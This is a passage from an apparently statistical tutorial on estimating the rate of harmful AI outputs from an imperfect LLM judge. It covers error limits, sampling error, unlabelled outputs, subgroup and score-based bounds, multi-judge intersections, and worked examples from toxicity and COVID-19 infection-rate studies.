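Kappa also depends on how common the harm is, so a value measured on a balanced test set does not apply to traffic. Assuming independent errors, the judge in the invented table, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.81%, would have a kappa of 0.65 on a half-harmful set but only 0.47 on traffic with 1.5% harm. Using 0.65 for the traffic would give an interval of 1.31% to 3.04%, while the correct kappa gives 0.96% to 4.14%.

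For language models, the bigger problem is that two runs of one judge aren't independent. They share the same training and instructions, so if the first run mislabels an output, the second probably will too. In the extreme case, a judge whose settings remove all randomness gives identical labels every time. Its kappa is 1, and the formula gives a harm rate of exactly 2%, however many mistakes the judge makes.

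Weaker dependence has a smaller effect in the same direction. Shared mistakes raise kappa above what independent errors would produce, which narrows the interval. Using two different models may help, but they can share training data and systematic errors, and they are unlikely to have equal error rates. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* calls the assumption of independent errors generally untenable even for medical tests, for instance when two tests use the same type of sample.

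Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If each run flags 2% of the 20,000 outputs and kappa is 0.8, two runs disagree on about 157 outputs. One run must be wrong on each of these, so at least one run made 79 or more mistakes, a total error of about 0.39%. This holds whether or not the runs' errors are independent. It rules out the claim that every run's total error is below 0.39%, but it sets no upper limit on total error.

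### Limits from expert opinion

Sometimes the only basis for a limit is the opinion of people who know the judge well. In that case, the analyst should show how the interval changes over a grid of limits instead of choosing one pair. For a flag rate of 2%:

| | β = 10% | β = 20% | β = 40% | β = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25% | 1.75% to 2.22% | 1.75% to 2.50% | 1.75% to 3.33% | 1.75% to 5.00% |
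| α = 0.5% | 1.51% to 2.22% | 1.51% to 2.50% | 1.51% to 3.33% | 1.51% to 5.00% |
| α = 1% | 1.01% to 2.22% | 1.01% to 2.50% | 1.01% to 3.33% | 1.01% to 5.00% |
| α = 2% | 0 to 2.22% | 0 to 2.50% | 0 to 3.33% | 0 to 5.00% |

Readers can find the cell that matches their own view of the judge. The validation counts at the start of this section support an α of about 1% and a β of about 19%, so anyone who prefers the top row or the left-hand column is relying on something other than those counts.

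Gelman and Carpenter did much the same for the Santa Clara data by varying how much they assumed error rates differ between studies. The middle of their estimate barely moved, but the ends of the interval did, which readers could not have seen from a single interval. The upper end was almost unconstrained when they allowed sensitivity to vary widely.

If experts disagree, the cautious choice is to keep every harm rate that at least one of them allows. Suppose one expert accepts α = 0.5% and β = 40%, and another accepts α = 2% and β = 10%. Their intervals are 1.51% to 3.33% and 0 to 2.22%, so together they allow anything from 0 to 3.33%. The analyst should collect the experts' limits before anyone sees the flag rate q. Once q is known, it is too easy to settle on an α just below it, which always produces a lower bound above zero.

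It may be easier to start from the claim someone wants to make. If the judge flags 2% of outputs, claiming that the harm rate is below 3% requires assuming that the judge misses less than a third of harmful outputs. Claiming that the harm rate is at least 1% requires assuming a false positive rate of at most about 1.01%. Experts who can't put a number on the judge's sensitivity may still be willing to say whether it catches more than two in three harmful outputs.

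## Adding sampling error and unjudged outputs

The formulas so far assume that the flag rate q is known and that the judge labelled every output. If the 20,000 outputs are a random sample from larger traffic, the flag rate of that traffic may differ somewhat from 2%. The judge may also have left some outputs unlabelled. Both problems widen the interval, but by very different amounts.

### A confidence limit for the flag rate at each end

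Both ends of the separate-limits interval rise with q. To allow for sampling error, we put a lower confidence limit for q into the formula for the lower end and an upper confidence limit into the formula for the upper end. The exact limits from the previous section work here too. For 400 flags in 20,000 outputs, the one-sided 95% limits are 1.84% and 2.17%. With α = 1% and β = 20%, the ends become

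(1.84% − 1%)/0.99 = 0.85% and 2.17%/0.8 = 2.71%

With q known exactly, the interval ran from 1.01% to 2.5%, a width of 1.49 percentage points. Sampling error widens it to 1.86 points, so about 80% of the width comes from not knowing the judge's errors and 20% from sampling. The same substitution works for the total-error interval, q ± λ.

Sampling error matters more when there are few flags. If the judge flagged none of the 20,000 outputs, the formula with q = 0 would give a harm rate of exactly zero, which the sample doesn't justify. The upper 95% limit for q is 0.015%, so with β = 20% the harm rate could be as high as 0.019%.

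These limits assume that the company sampled the outputs independently. If it sampled whole conversations instead, and the 400 flags came from 100 conversations with four flagged outputs each, the sampling error would be about twice as large. The interval would then be roughly 0.68% to 2.91%.

With a cruder method, the lower bound can fall to zero. Chen and colleagues offer a simple band, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that holds for any sample size and any flag rate. In the example, it puts q within about 1.05 percentage points of 2%. That margin is five times the usual one because the band allows for the sampling error that q would have if half of all outputs were flagged. The harm rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 3.8%. They describe the band as conservative and mention tighter alternatives. For rare harms, the exact limits are much better.

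If the company only wants the harm rate of these 20,000 outputs, q has no sampling error and this step is unnecessary. Similarly, Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, gave no measure of sampling precision because the official test counts covered everyone tested in each place. To calculate one, they would have had to treat each population as a random draw from a set of imaginary populations.

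### Dividing the error allowance

When α and β come from a validation set, the interval depends on four estimated limits (α, β, and a lower and an upper limit for q). As before, we divide the 5% allowance equally, which gives each limit a 1.25% chance of failure. The validation counts below are from the previous section.

| Limit | Data | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for q | 400 flags in 20,000 outputs | 1.784% |
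| Upper limit for q | 400 flags in 20,000 outputs | 2.233% |
| α | 0 wrong flags on 300 benign outputs | 1.450% |
| β | 12 misses on 100 harmful outputs | 21.2% |

The harm rate is then between 0.34% and 2.83%. If we kept these values of α and β but knew that q was exactly 2%, the interval would be 0.56% to 2.54%. So the judge again accounts for about 80% of the width, although part of that share now reflects the small number of validation labels. More labels help much more than more traffic, provided that the judge's observed error rates stay the same:

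| Outputs judged | Expert labels | Interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 400 | 0.34% to 2.83% | 2.5 |
| 2,000,000 | 400 | 0.54% to 2.57% | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 1.64% to 2.61% | 1.0 |

With 4,000 labels, uncertainty about q accounts for about half of the remaining width, and it becomes worthwhile to judge more outputs.

The four chances of failure don't have to be equal. The validation set is small, so its limits loosen quickly as we demand more confidence. If we allow the limits on α and β a 2% chance of failure each and the two limits on q 0.5% each, the interval becomes 0.46% to 2.85%. The lower end improves by more than the upper end worsens. The analyst should choose the split before seeing the results, since trying several and keeping the best would raise the true chance of failure above 5%.

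Chen and colleagues divided the allowance in this way for their three language models. With a sensitivity limit and a specificity limit for each model, they had six limits and allowed each a failure chance of one sixth of 5%. The interval for the toxicity rate widened from 49.7%–70.7% to 46.8%–74.4%. They did not add sampling error in the flag rates, and they note that a fully rigorous calculation would include it and take the error limits from a separate set of responses.

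### Covering the whole set or only the true harm rate

A 95% confidence interval for a bounded harm rate can be designed to contain either the whole identified set or the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, prove that any interval covers the true value at least as often as it covers the whole set. An interval designed to cover the set is therefore wider than necessary if the goal is to cover only the true value.

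With the error limits again fixed at α = 1% and β = 20%, the interval that covers the whole set is 0.82% to 2.75%, because both confidence limits for q must hold at once and so each may fail only 2.5% of the time. To cover the true harm rate, each confidence limit may fail 5% of the time, which gives the 0.85% to 2.71% calculated above.

This works because the true rate cannot be near both ends of a wide set. Suppose it is 1.01%, the lower end. The interval will start too high about 5% of the time. It is practically impossible for it to end too low, because the upper end would have to fall from about 2.7% to below 1.01%, and the sample is too large for that. The same argument applies in reverse if the true rate is at the upper end, and misses are rarer still if it is in the middle. We don't know where it is, so we use a one-sided 95% limit at each end, which makes a 90% interval for the whole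 set a 95% interval for the true rate.

With fixed limits, this shortens the interval by only 0.07 percentage points. It helps more when α and β are estimates. We can then allow each end a 5% chance of failure and split that 5% between the two limits it depends on. The interval shrinks from 0.34%–2.83% to 0.60%–2.76%.

According to Imbens and Manski, the choice of interval depends on the application. A company that publishes a harm rate can use the shorter interval, but an auditor who wants to be sure of including every rate the assumptions allow needs the wider one.

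### When the set is narrow

With a normal approximation, we can calculate both kinds of interval by moving each end outward by a number of standard errors, called the critical value. The critical value is 1.96 for an interval meant to cover the whole set, and 1.645 for one meant to cover only the true value when the set is wide.

1.645 is too small when the identified set is very narrow. If we knew the judge was perfect, the set would be the single value q, and an interval around the estimate could miss it on either side. Using 1.645 would then cover the harm rate only 90% of the time. It would also, strangely, make the interval for a judge with slight, unknown errors shorter than the standard interval for a perfect judge.

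Imbens and Manski avoid this by making the critical value C depend on the width of the set:

Φ(C + w/σ) − Φ(−C) = 95%

Here w is the estimated width of the identified set, σ is the larger of the standard errors of its two ends, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The left side is the probability of covering a harm rate that lies exactly at one end of the set. The chance of missing it on the near side is Φ(−C), and the chance of missing it on the far side is 1 − Φ(C + w/σ). As the set gets wider, the far side stops mattering and C falls:

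| Width of the set, in standard errors | Critical value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.65 |
| 12 (the running example) | 1.64 |

For a flag rate of 2%, only very tight limits on the judge's errors, such as α = 0.05% and β = 2%, would bring the width below one standard error.

The formula was meant to give uniform coverage, meaning that one sample size is large enough for every possible width. Without uniformity, an interval could reach 95% coverage for each width given enough data, but need larger and larger samples as the width shrinks. An analyst would then not know whether a given sample was large enough.

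Stoye (2009), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found a gap in Imbens and Manski's argument for the case where the width is estimated. They had implicitly assumed that the estimated width becomes extremely accurate as the true width approaches zero, a property called superefficiency. The assumption holds when the width comes from missing data, because if no data are missing in the population, none are missing in the sample, and the estimated width is exactly zero. But if the two ends come from separate estimates, random error can make a set of zero width look wide. The formula then gives too small a critical value, and the interval covers the true rate less than 95% of the time.

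Stoye (2007), a working version of the paper, proposes an interval without this weakness. When the estimated width falls below a threshold, the method treats it as zero, which keeps the critical values large for narrow sets. The method also uses a separate critical value at each end and accounts for the correlation between the two estimates. If the estimated lower end is far above the estimated upper end, the interval is empty, and the analyst should reject the assumptions.

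For one judge with fixed α and β, both ends come from the same flag rate and cannot cross. The original formula is therefore safe in that case. The correction could matter if the lower end came from one judge and the upper end from another. An analyst who is unsure can use 1.96 at both ends.

### Outputs the judge never labelled

A judge may time out on a very long output or refuse to label one that describes violence. Let r be the share of outputs that it did label, and let L and U be the ends of the interval for those outputs. The unjudged outputs could all be benign or all be harmful, so the overall harm rate is between

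rL and rU + (1 − r)

Imbens and Manski use the same form for an average with missing data. When they know the average among the observed cases, L and U are equal and the width equals the missing share.

Suppose the 20,000 judged outputs are 95% of a batch of 21,053, so that 1,053 have no label. With L = 1.01% and U = 2.5%, the harm rate is between 0.96% and about 7.4%. A missing share of 5% adds almost 5 points to the upper end and has little effect on the lower end:

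| Share unjudged | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.01% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 0.96% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 51.3% |

The effect of sampling error seems small compared with that of unjudged outputs. If 5% of outputs are unjudged, the interval of 0.60% to 2.76%, which allows for errors in q, α and β, widens to 0.57% to 7.6%.

Recording every time-out as "benign" hides the problem. The flag rate becomes 400 out of 21,053, or 1.9%, and with β = 20% the upper end appears to be 2.4%. But if an analyst tested β on outputs that the judge labelled, the test gives no evidence about how often harmful outputs cause time-outs.

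The worst-case assumption about unjudged outputs is unnecessary when the company chose at random which outputs to judge. If it drew 20,000 outputs at random from 10 million, the other 9,980,000 differ from the sample only by sampling error, which the confidence limits already allow for. Time-outs and refusals are not random, because they depend on the output's content. A judge that refuses to label outputs about weapons will leave unlabelled some of the outputs most likely to be harmful.

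Experts can fill much of this gap cheaply. Suppose they read a random 100 of the 1,053 unjudged outputs and find 5 harmful. The exact one-sided 95% limits for the harm rate among unjudged outputs are 2.0% and 10.2%. If we ignore other sampling error, the overall interval becomes 1.06% to 2.89%. These 100 labels remove about 4.5 points from the upper end. (The two new limits also need a share of the error allowance.)

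### Infection rates when few people were tested

Untested people in an epidemic are like unjudged outputs, and early in the COVID-19 pandemic nearly everyone was untested. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, New York 1.7% and Italy 1.2%. Manski and Molinari combined these figures with assumptions about test errors to bound the share of people who had ever been infected. They assumed that every positive result was correct and that 10% to 40% of negative results were wrong, limits that Stoye later criticised.

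Without an assumption about untested people, the bounds would have been at least 98 percentage points wide in all three places, even with a perfect test. Manski and Molinari therefore assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people, an assumption they called "testing monotonicity". This was reasonable because most places tested only people who had symptoms or had been close to a known case.

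In Illinois, 19.5% of tests were positive. If 40% of the negative results were wrong, then 51.7% of the tested people had been infected (19.5% + 0.4 × 80.5%). Under testing monotonicity, the infection rate among untested people could be equally high but no higher, so 51.7% is also the upper bound for the whole state. The lower bound assumes that no untested person was infected.

| Place | Positive tests | Bounds on the infection rate |
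|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% |
| New York | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% |
| Italy | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% |

These bounds are wide, but they excluded 12.5%, the death rate among confirmed cases in Italy, which many people were using. If the official death count was right, dividing it by the possible numbers of infections put the death rate among all infected Italians between 0.1% and 8.6%. Manski and Molinari did not narrow the bounds further because they saw no credible assumption that would justify it.

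Stoye's paper on infection rates narrowed the bounds by assuming a test sensitivity of 70% to 95% and making a second assumption about how strongly testing targeted the infected. He measured targeting by κ (unrelated to the kappa coefficient), the odds that an infected person was tested divided by the odds that an uninfected person was. By Bayes' theorem, κ is also the odds of infection among tested people divided by the odds among untested people. Testing monotonicity means only that κ is at least 1.

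In Illinois, if the test's sensitivity is at least 70%, then at most 19.5%/0.7 = 27.9% of tested people were infected, which corresponds to odds of 0.386. If κ is at least 3, the odds among untested people are at most a third of that, 0.129, or a rate of 11.4%. Weighting the two groups by size gives an upper bound of 11.5% for the state.

| Upper bound on 6 April | Manski and Molinari | Stoye, κ at least 1 | κ at least 2 | κ at least 3 |
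|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 51.7% | 27.9% | 16.2% | 11.5% |
| New York | 64.5% | 58.3% | 41.4% | 32.2% |
| Italy | 51.0% | 26.3% | 15.3% | 10.8% |

In the column for κ of at least 1, the whole improvement comes from limiting sensitivity instead of the share of negative results that are wrong. The improvement changed how the minimum death rate among infected Italians compared with that of influenza, which people cared about at the time. By 24 April, Manski and Molinari's limits implied that at least 0.10% of infected Italians had died, which is close to the death rate of influenza, while Stoye's limits implied at least 0.26%.

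Larger values of κ are harder to defend, because nobody had measured how strongly testing targeted the infected. An upper limit on κ would raise the lower bound, since that bound assumes every infected person was tested. Even a generous limit of 100 raises Italy's lower bound for 24 April from 0.34% to 0.47%.

A company can use the same method if a filter that uses little compute picks out suspicious outputs for the judge. Suppose the filter sends the judge 5% of traffic, and the harm rate among those outputs is between 1.01% and 2.5%. Without an assumption about the unsent outputs, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 95.1%. If the unsent outputs are no more harmful than the sent ones, the upper end falls to 2.5%. If their odds of being harmful are at most a third as high, the upper end is 0.93%.

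Outputs left unjudged because of time-outs or refusals may well be more harmful than the judged ones, so here the assumption has to allow for a higher rate of harm among them. In the batch with 5% unjudged, suppose the odds of harm among unjudged outputs are at most ten times the odds among judged outputs. At most 20.4% of the unjudged outputs are harmful in that case, and the upper end for the whole batch is 3.4% instead of 7.4%.

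## Narrowing the interval with subgroups, scores and several judges

Every interval so far has used one number from the judge, its overall flag rate. A company usually has more information, such as the topic or product each output came from, scores from the judge instead of yes-or-no answers, or a second judge's labels for the same outputs. This information can narrow the interval even when the limits on the judge's errors stay the same.

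### Bounding each group separately

Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 outputs are about sensitive topics such as medicine, chemistry or computer security, and the judge flags 310 of them, or 15.5%. The other 18,000 are about ordinary topics, and the judge flags 90 of them, or 0.5%. The overall flag rate is still 2%, or 400 of 20,000.

If the judge wrongly flags at most 1% of benign outputs in each group, we apply the separate-limits formula to each group and add the results. At least (15.5% − 1%)/0.99 = 14.65% of the sensitive outputs are harmful, or about 293. The judge flags less than 1% of outputs on ordinary topics, so all 90 of those flags could be wrong, and the lower end for that group is zero. At least 293 of the 20,000 outputs are therefore harmful, which raises the overall lower end from 1.01% to 1.46%.

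The overall formula gave a lower figure because it allowed for wrong flags that could not have happened. A false positive rate of 1% would produce about 180 wrong flags among the ordinary outputs, but the judge flagged only 90 of those outputs. Splitting the traffic raises the lower end only if some group has a flag rate below α. With flag rates of 3.8% and 1.8% in the two groups, the overall rate would still be 2% and the lower end would stay at 1.01%.

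Dividing the traffic into groups doesn't change the upper end if β is the same in every group. The upper end is the flag rate divided by 1 − β, so the groups' upper ends average out to 2.5% however we divide the traffic. If the judge may miss up to 20% of the harm on sensitive topics but up to 50% on ordinary ones, the upper end rises to 2.84%.

The new lower end depends only on α in the sensitive group, because we have already assumed that every flag in the ordinary group could be wrong. An analyst can therefore use all the benign validation labels on sensitive topics. However, the limit is hardest to meet there. A benign answer about drug doses looks much more like a harmful output than a recipe does, so the false positive rate is probably higher in the sensitive group than in the traffic as a whole. If α for the sensitive group were 3%, the lower end would be 1.29%. At about 6%, it would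 be 1.01%, the same as without splitting the traffic.

The groups must also be defined by something other than the judge's verdict. If we made the 400 flagged outputs a group, every benign output in it would be a wrong flag, so the group's false positive rate would be 100% if it contained any benign outputs. We therefore couldn't rely on the 2% lower end that the formula would give.

### Learning the limits from the groups' flag rates

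With a stronger assumption, the groups can supply the limits themselves. Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in every group, so that the groups differ only in how much harm they contain. Suppose also that it flags harmful outputs more readily than benign ones. Each group's flag rate is then

q_g = sπ_g + fpr × (1 − π_g)

where π_g is the group's harm rate. This is a weighted average of s and fpr, so it lies between them. The false positive rate can't exceed the lowest group flag rate, and sensitivity can't be below the highest. We can therefore use the lowest flag rate as α and 1 minus the highest as β, which gives

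(q − q_min)/(1 − q_min) ≤ π ≤ q/q_max

*Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* derives these bounds and proves that they are sharp. With group flag rates of 0.5% and 15.5%, the bounds place the harm rate between 1.51% and 12.9% without any expert labels.

At the lower end, the judge catches every harmful output and wrongly flags 0.5% of benign ones, so the ordinary group contains no harmful outputs. At the upper end, it flags no benign outputs but catches only 15.5% of harmful ones. All 2,000 sensitive outputs would then be harmful, along with about 580 ordinary ones. Any judge between these extremes gives each group a harm rate between 0 and 100%, so the flag rates don't rule it out.

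The upper end is weak because the judge leaves most outputs unflagged even in the sensitive group. To learn from flag rates alone that β is at most 20%, we would need a group in which the judge flags at least 80% of outputs. Combining the learned α with an assumed β of 20% gives a much more useful interval, 1.51% to 2.5%.

Without the assumption that the judge is more likely to flag harmful items than harmless ones, the harm rate could also lie in a second range, as with the kappa coefficient, here between 87.1% and 98.5%. The assumption is usually safe, but even a poor judge can satisfy it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) expresses it as a requirement that the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1. For the smallest model tested there, they added up to 0.908. That model accepted about 88% of the items it should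 have accepted and 79% of those it should have rejected.

Equal error rates across groups are much harder to believe. If the judge wrongly flagged 15.5% of benign outputs on sensitive topics and 0.5% on ordinary ones, it would produce exactly these flag rates with no harm anywhere. An analyst couldn't detect this from the flag rates, because a perfect judge could also have produced them. The assumption is also easy to abuse, because the groups don't have to be part of the traffic. A company could run the judge on a batch of translated weather reports, find that it flags 0.1% of them, and claim a lower end of 1.90%. Chen and colleagues extend the same idea to panels of several labels and recommend it only when the errors are plausibly stable across groups.

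If we split the traffic into very small groups, such as a hundred groups of 200, the judge may flag nothing in one of them by chance. That wouldn't prove that it never makes a wrong flag, because the exact upper limit on the flag rate is still 1.5% when none of 200 outputs are flagged. For the 18,000 ordinary outputs, the limit is about 0.6%, and using it in place of 0.5% lowers the bottom of the interval from 1.51% to 1.41%.

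Econometricians use the term "exclusion restriction" for the assumption that the harm rate varies across groups but the judge's error rates do not. Henry, Kitamura and Salanié (2014) showed that this assumption narrows the harm rate to a set of possible values. *Inference on two component mixtures under tail restrictions* (Jochmans, Henry and Salanié, 2021) narrows it to a single value by adding a restriction on extreme measurements. For a judge that gives graded scores, the restriction might be that the ratio of benign to harmful outputs approaches zero as the score rises, and that the ratio of harmful to benign outputs approaches zero as it falls.

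### Comparing two releases

Suppose the judge flags 2% of one release's outputs and 3% of the next release's. With α = 1% and β = 20% for both, the first release's harm rate is between 1.01% and 2.5% and the second's is between 2.02% and 3.75%. The second rate minus the first could be from −0.48 to +2.74 percentage points, so we can't say which release is more harmful.

This calculation lets the judge be at its strictest on one release and its most lenient on the other. If it has the same error rates on both, we can subtract one flag-rate equation from the other:

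q₂ − q₁ = (s − fpr)(π₂ − π₁)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this relation to study comparisons between models. The quantity s − fpr, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and benign outputs at the same rate. With our limits, J is between 0.79 and 1, so the second release's harm rate is higher by 1 to 1.27 percentage points.

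The direction of the change no longer depends on the limits. Any judge that beats chance and errs equally on both releases gets it right. The ratio of the two harm rates, (3% − fpr)/(2% − fpr), doesn't depend on sensitivity either. It is between 1.5 and 2 if the false positive rate is between 0 and 1%. (If each release's 20,000 outputs are a random sample, the difference in flag rates also has a 95% margin of about 0.3 points either way.)

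An analyst who doubts that the error rates are identical can allow them to differ slightly:

| Assumption, in addition to α = 1% and β = 20% | Difference in harm rate, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.48 to 2.74 |
| False positive rates within 0.2 points of each other, sensitivities within 5 points | 0.70 to 1.63 |
| Identical error rates | 1 to 1.27 |

When harm is rare, the false positive rate matters most. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the first release's benign outputs and 1.5% of the second's, perhaps because the second release adds safety warnings that mention dangerous things. This would explain almost all of the difference in flag rates, even if the two releases were equally harmful.

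There is good evidence that a judge's error rates change with what it reads. Fiedler had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judge the reasoning of two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. On biology questions, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the judge's raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen 2.5's answers widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

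*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more systematic pattern, in which judges overrate models that are less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. This happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. A developer that uses its own model as a judge should therefore not assume, when adding another company's model to the comparison, that the judge's errors stay the same.

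To test the assumption, experts have to label outputs from both releases. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the interval for the difference includes zero. On biology, the difference was −0.29 with an interval of −0.46 to −0.13, so the assumption clearly failed the test. Fiedler adds that passing doesn't prove the error rates are equal. On mathematics, the interval for Mistral Large did include zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points when the models were practically tied.

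For rare harms, J is the wrong quantity to test by itself, because it stays the same when sensitivity and the false positive rate change by the same amount. If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5% on the first release, and 81% and 1.5% on the second, J is 79.5% both times. The flag rates of 2% and 3% then both correspond to a harm rate of 1.89%.

This happened with Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large accepted 36% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, a clear difference, but it also accepted a somewhat larger share of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma 3 led by 9.3 points in the judge's verdicts, while the true gap was 1.2 points. Comparing the false positive rates and the sensitivities separately is safer than comparing J.

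The test also needs more labels than people may expect. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) examined an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in answers to six kinds of prompt about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. Over 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect). Its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one kind of prompt to 33.3% for another.

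Even so, a statistical test didn't reject equal false positive rates, because each kind of prompt had only 20 to 38 negative responses. Crayton estimates that it would take 292 negatives per kind to detect a 10-point difference at rates of about 20% to 30%. We would need roughly 1,550 benign outputs from each release to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 0.5% to 1.5%.

Crayton also compared the scorer with a second rater on 300 matched cases. For one pair of prompts, the difference was 9.3 points by the scorer's ratings and 2.3 by the second rater's. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both. The second rater was another language model, so the study measures disagreement between two AI systems but does not show which was right.

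If labels are scarce, experts can instead read every flag from both releases. Suppose they confirm 280 of the first release's 400 flags and 460 of the second's 600. With β = 20%, now covering harm that either the judge or the experts miss, the harm rate is 1.4% to 1.75% for the first release and 2.3% to 2.88% for the second. The second release's harm rate is therefore at least 0.55 percentage points higher. This result doesn't assume that the judge made equal errors on both releases.

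### Using scores instead of flags

Many judges can give a score, such as a probability of harm. The score can also be the share of repeated runs in which the judge flags the output. Limits then apply to average scores. Suppose harmful outputs score at least a on average, and benign outputs score at most 1 − b on average. The separate-limits formula still works if the average score replaces the flag rate, 1 − b replaces α, and 1 − a replaces β. But the formula uses only the average, and the full distribution of scores contains more information.

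Suppose we run the judge five times on each of the 20,000 outputs:

| Runs that flagged the output | Score | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 19,400 |

The scores add up to 400, so the average is 2%. If harmful outputs average at least 0.8 and benign ones at most 0.01, the formula gives the same interval as before, 1.01% to 2.5%. At the upper end, 500 harmful outputs would have to average 0.8, for a total of 400. But the 500 highest scores add up to only 380, so no set of 500 outputs can average 0.8.

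Chen and colleagues turn this check into a general method. To test a harm rate π, the method treats the highest-scoring share π of outputs as harmful. This gives the harmful outputs the highest possible average score and the benign outputs the lowest. If both averages satisfy their limits, π is possible. Otherwise π is impossible, because no other choice of harmful outputs can satisfy both limits. Repeating the test for every π gives the sharp set, which is either empty or a single interval.

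In the example, the 450 highest scores add up to 360, an average of exactly 0.8. Any larger number of harmful outputs would bring the average below the limit, so the upper end falls from 2.5% to 2.25%. The lower end hardly changes, because the formula required only about 202 outputs with the maximum score and 200 have it.

The gain was larger in Chen and colleagues' simulation, where both kinds of output had widely spread scores. Each item had five labels, 65% of items were truly positive, and the average score was 0.568. With a and b both set to 0.7, the formula gives an interval of 38.3% to 81.2%. The sharp set is 47.9% to 78.4%, which cuts the width from 42.9 to 30.5 percentage points.

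We can check by hand that one of the excluded values, 80% positive, is impossible. Under the formula, the positive items would have to average at least 0.7, but the top 80% of scores average only 0.69. The simpler calculation, 0.568/0.8 = 0.71, doesn't rule out 80% because it assumes the other 20% of items all scored zero, when only 11.8% did.

The scores helped less when the limits were looser. When a and b were 0.6, the lower end rose from 28.0% to 31.7% and the upper end stayed at 94.7%. The simulation used exact population shares, so it shows what the distribution adds without sampling error.

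Another advantage of scores is that their distribution can contradict the assumed limits on average scores, whereas a flag rate can never contradict the upper limits α and β. Suppose a judge gives every output a score of 0.5. No group of outputs then averages 0.7 or more, or 0.3 or less, so no harm rate fits limits of a = b = 0.7. The formula uses only the average score, so it would still give an interval of 28.6% to 71.4% and not reveal the contradiction.

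An analyst who prefers flags can get several from one score by using different thresholds. A strict threshold produces few wrong flags and may give a better lower end, while a lenient one misses less and may give a better upper end. Each threshold needs its own validated limits. If the analyst tries ten thresholds and keeps the best result, all ten sets of limits have to hold at once, so the analyst has to divide the error allowance among them.

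### Combining several judges

If two judges label the same outputs, each gives an interval for the same harm rate. The true rate lies in both intervals if each judge's limits hold. Suppose a second, more cautious judge flags 1.4% of the outputs, wrongly flags at most 0.2% of benign ones and misses at most half of the harm. Its interval is 1.20% to 2.8%. The original judge's interval is 1.01% to 2.5%, so the two overlap from 1.20% to 2.5%.

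This intersection doesn't assume that the judges' errors are independent, and research on panels of judges suggests they aren't. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine carried only as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and to 2.9 on a set of safety-related comparisons. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Adding up votes as if they were independent would therefore make the interval far too narrow.

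The intersection uses only each judge's own flag rate. We can sometimes do better by also looking at which outputs they both flagged. Suppose two judges each flag 400 of the 20,000 outputs, each with α = 1% and β = 20%. Their separate intervals are identical, 1.01% to 2.5%, so intersecting them gains nothing. But suppose that they agree on only 250 of their flags:

| First judge | Second judge | Outputs | Harmful outputs at the upper end |
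|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 250 | 250 |
| Flags | Passes | 150 | 83 |
| Passes | Flags | 150 | 83 |
| Passes | Passes | 19,450 | 0 |
| Total | | 20,000 | 416 |

If 500 outputs were harmful, each judge would have to catch at least 400 of them, and two sets of 400 chosen from 500 must share at least 300. The judges agree on only 250 flags, so there can't be 500 harmful outputs. With 416 harmful outputs, each judge has to catch at least 333, and two sets of that size can share as few as 250. The upper end is therefore 416 outputs, or 2.08%.

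We can handle more judges or other kinds of limit with the linear programming described earlier. The unknowns are now the numbers of harmful outputs in each row of the table, and none can exceed the number of outputs in its row. For example, the first judge's limit on misses requires the first two rows to contain at least 80% of all the harmful outputs.

The joint labels can also show that a limit is false. If the judges had agreed on only 100 flags, the limits on misses would allow at most 166 harmful outputs, while the limits on wrong flags would require at least 202, so at least one of the limits would have to be wrong. Neither judge's flag rate alone would have shown this.

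Experts can also check directly how often outputs with a particular pattern of labels are harmful. If they establish that at least 90% of the 250 outputs flagged by both judges are harmful, there are at least 225 harmful outputs, and the lower end of the interval rises from 1.01% to about 1.13%. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing such patterns before looking at the main data, for the same reason as with thresholds.

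### The toxicity study

Chen and colleagues applied these methods to the toxicity data from several earlier examples. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same 1,000 responses as GPT-4 and Claude-2, and experts had found 65% of them toxic. The accuracy of these older models is a poor guide to that of current judges, but the comparison between methods doesn't depend on it.

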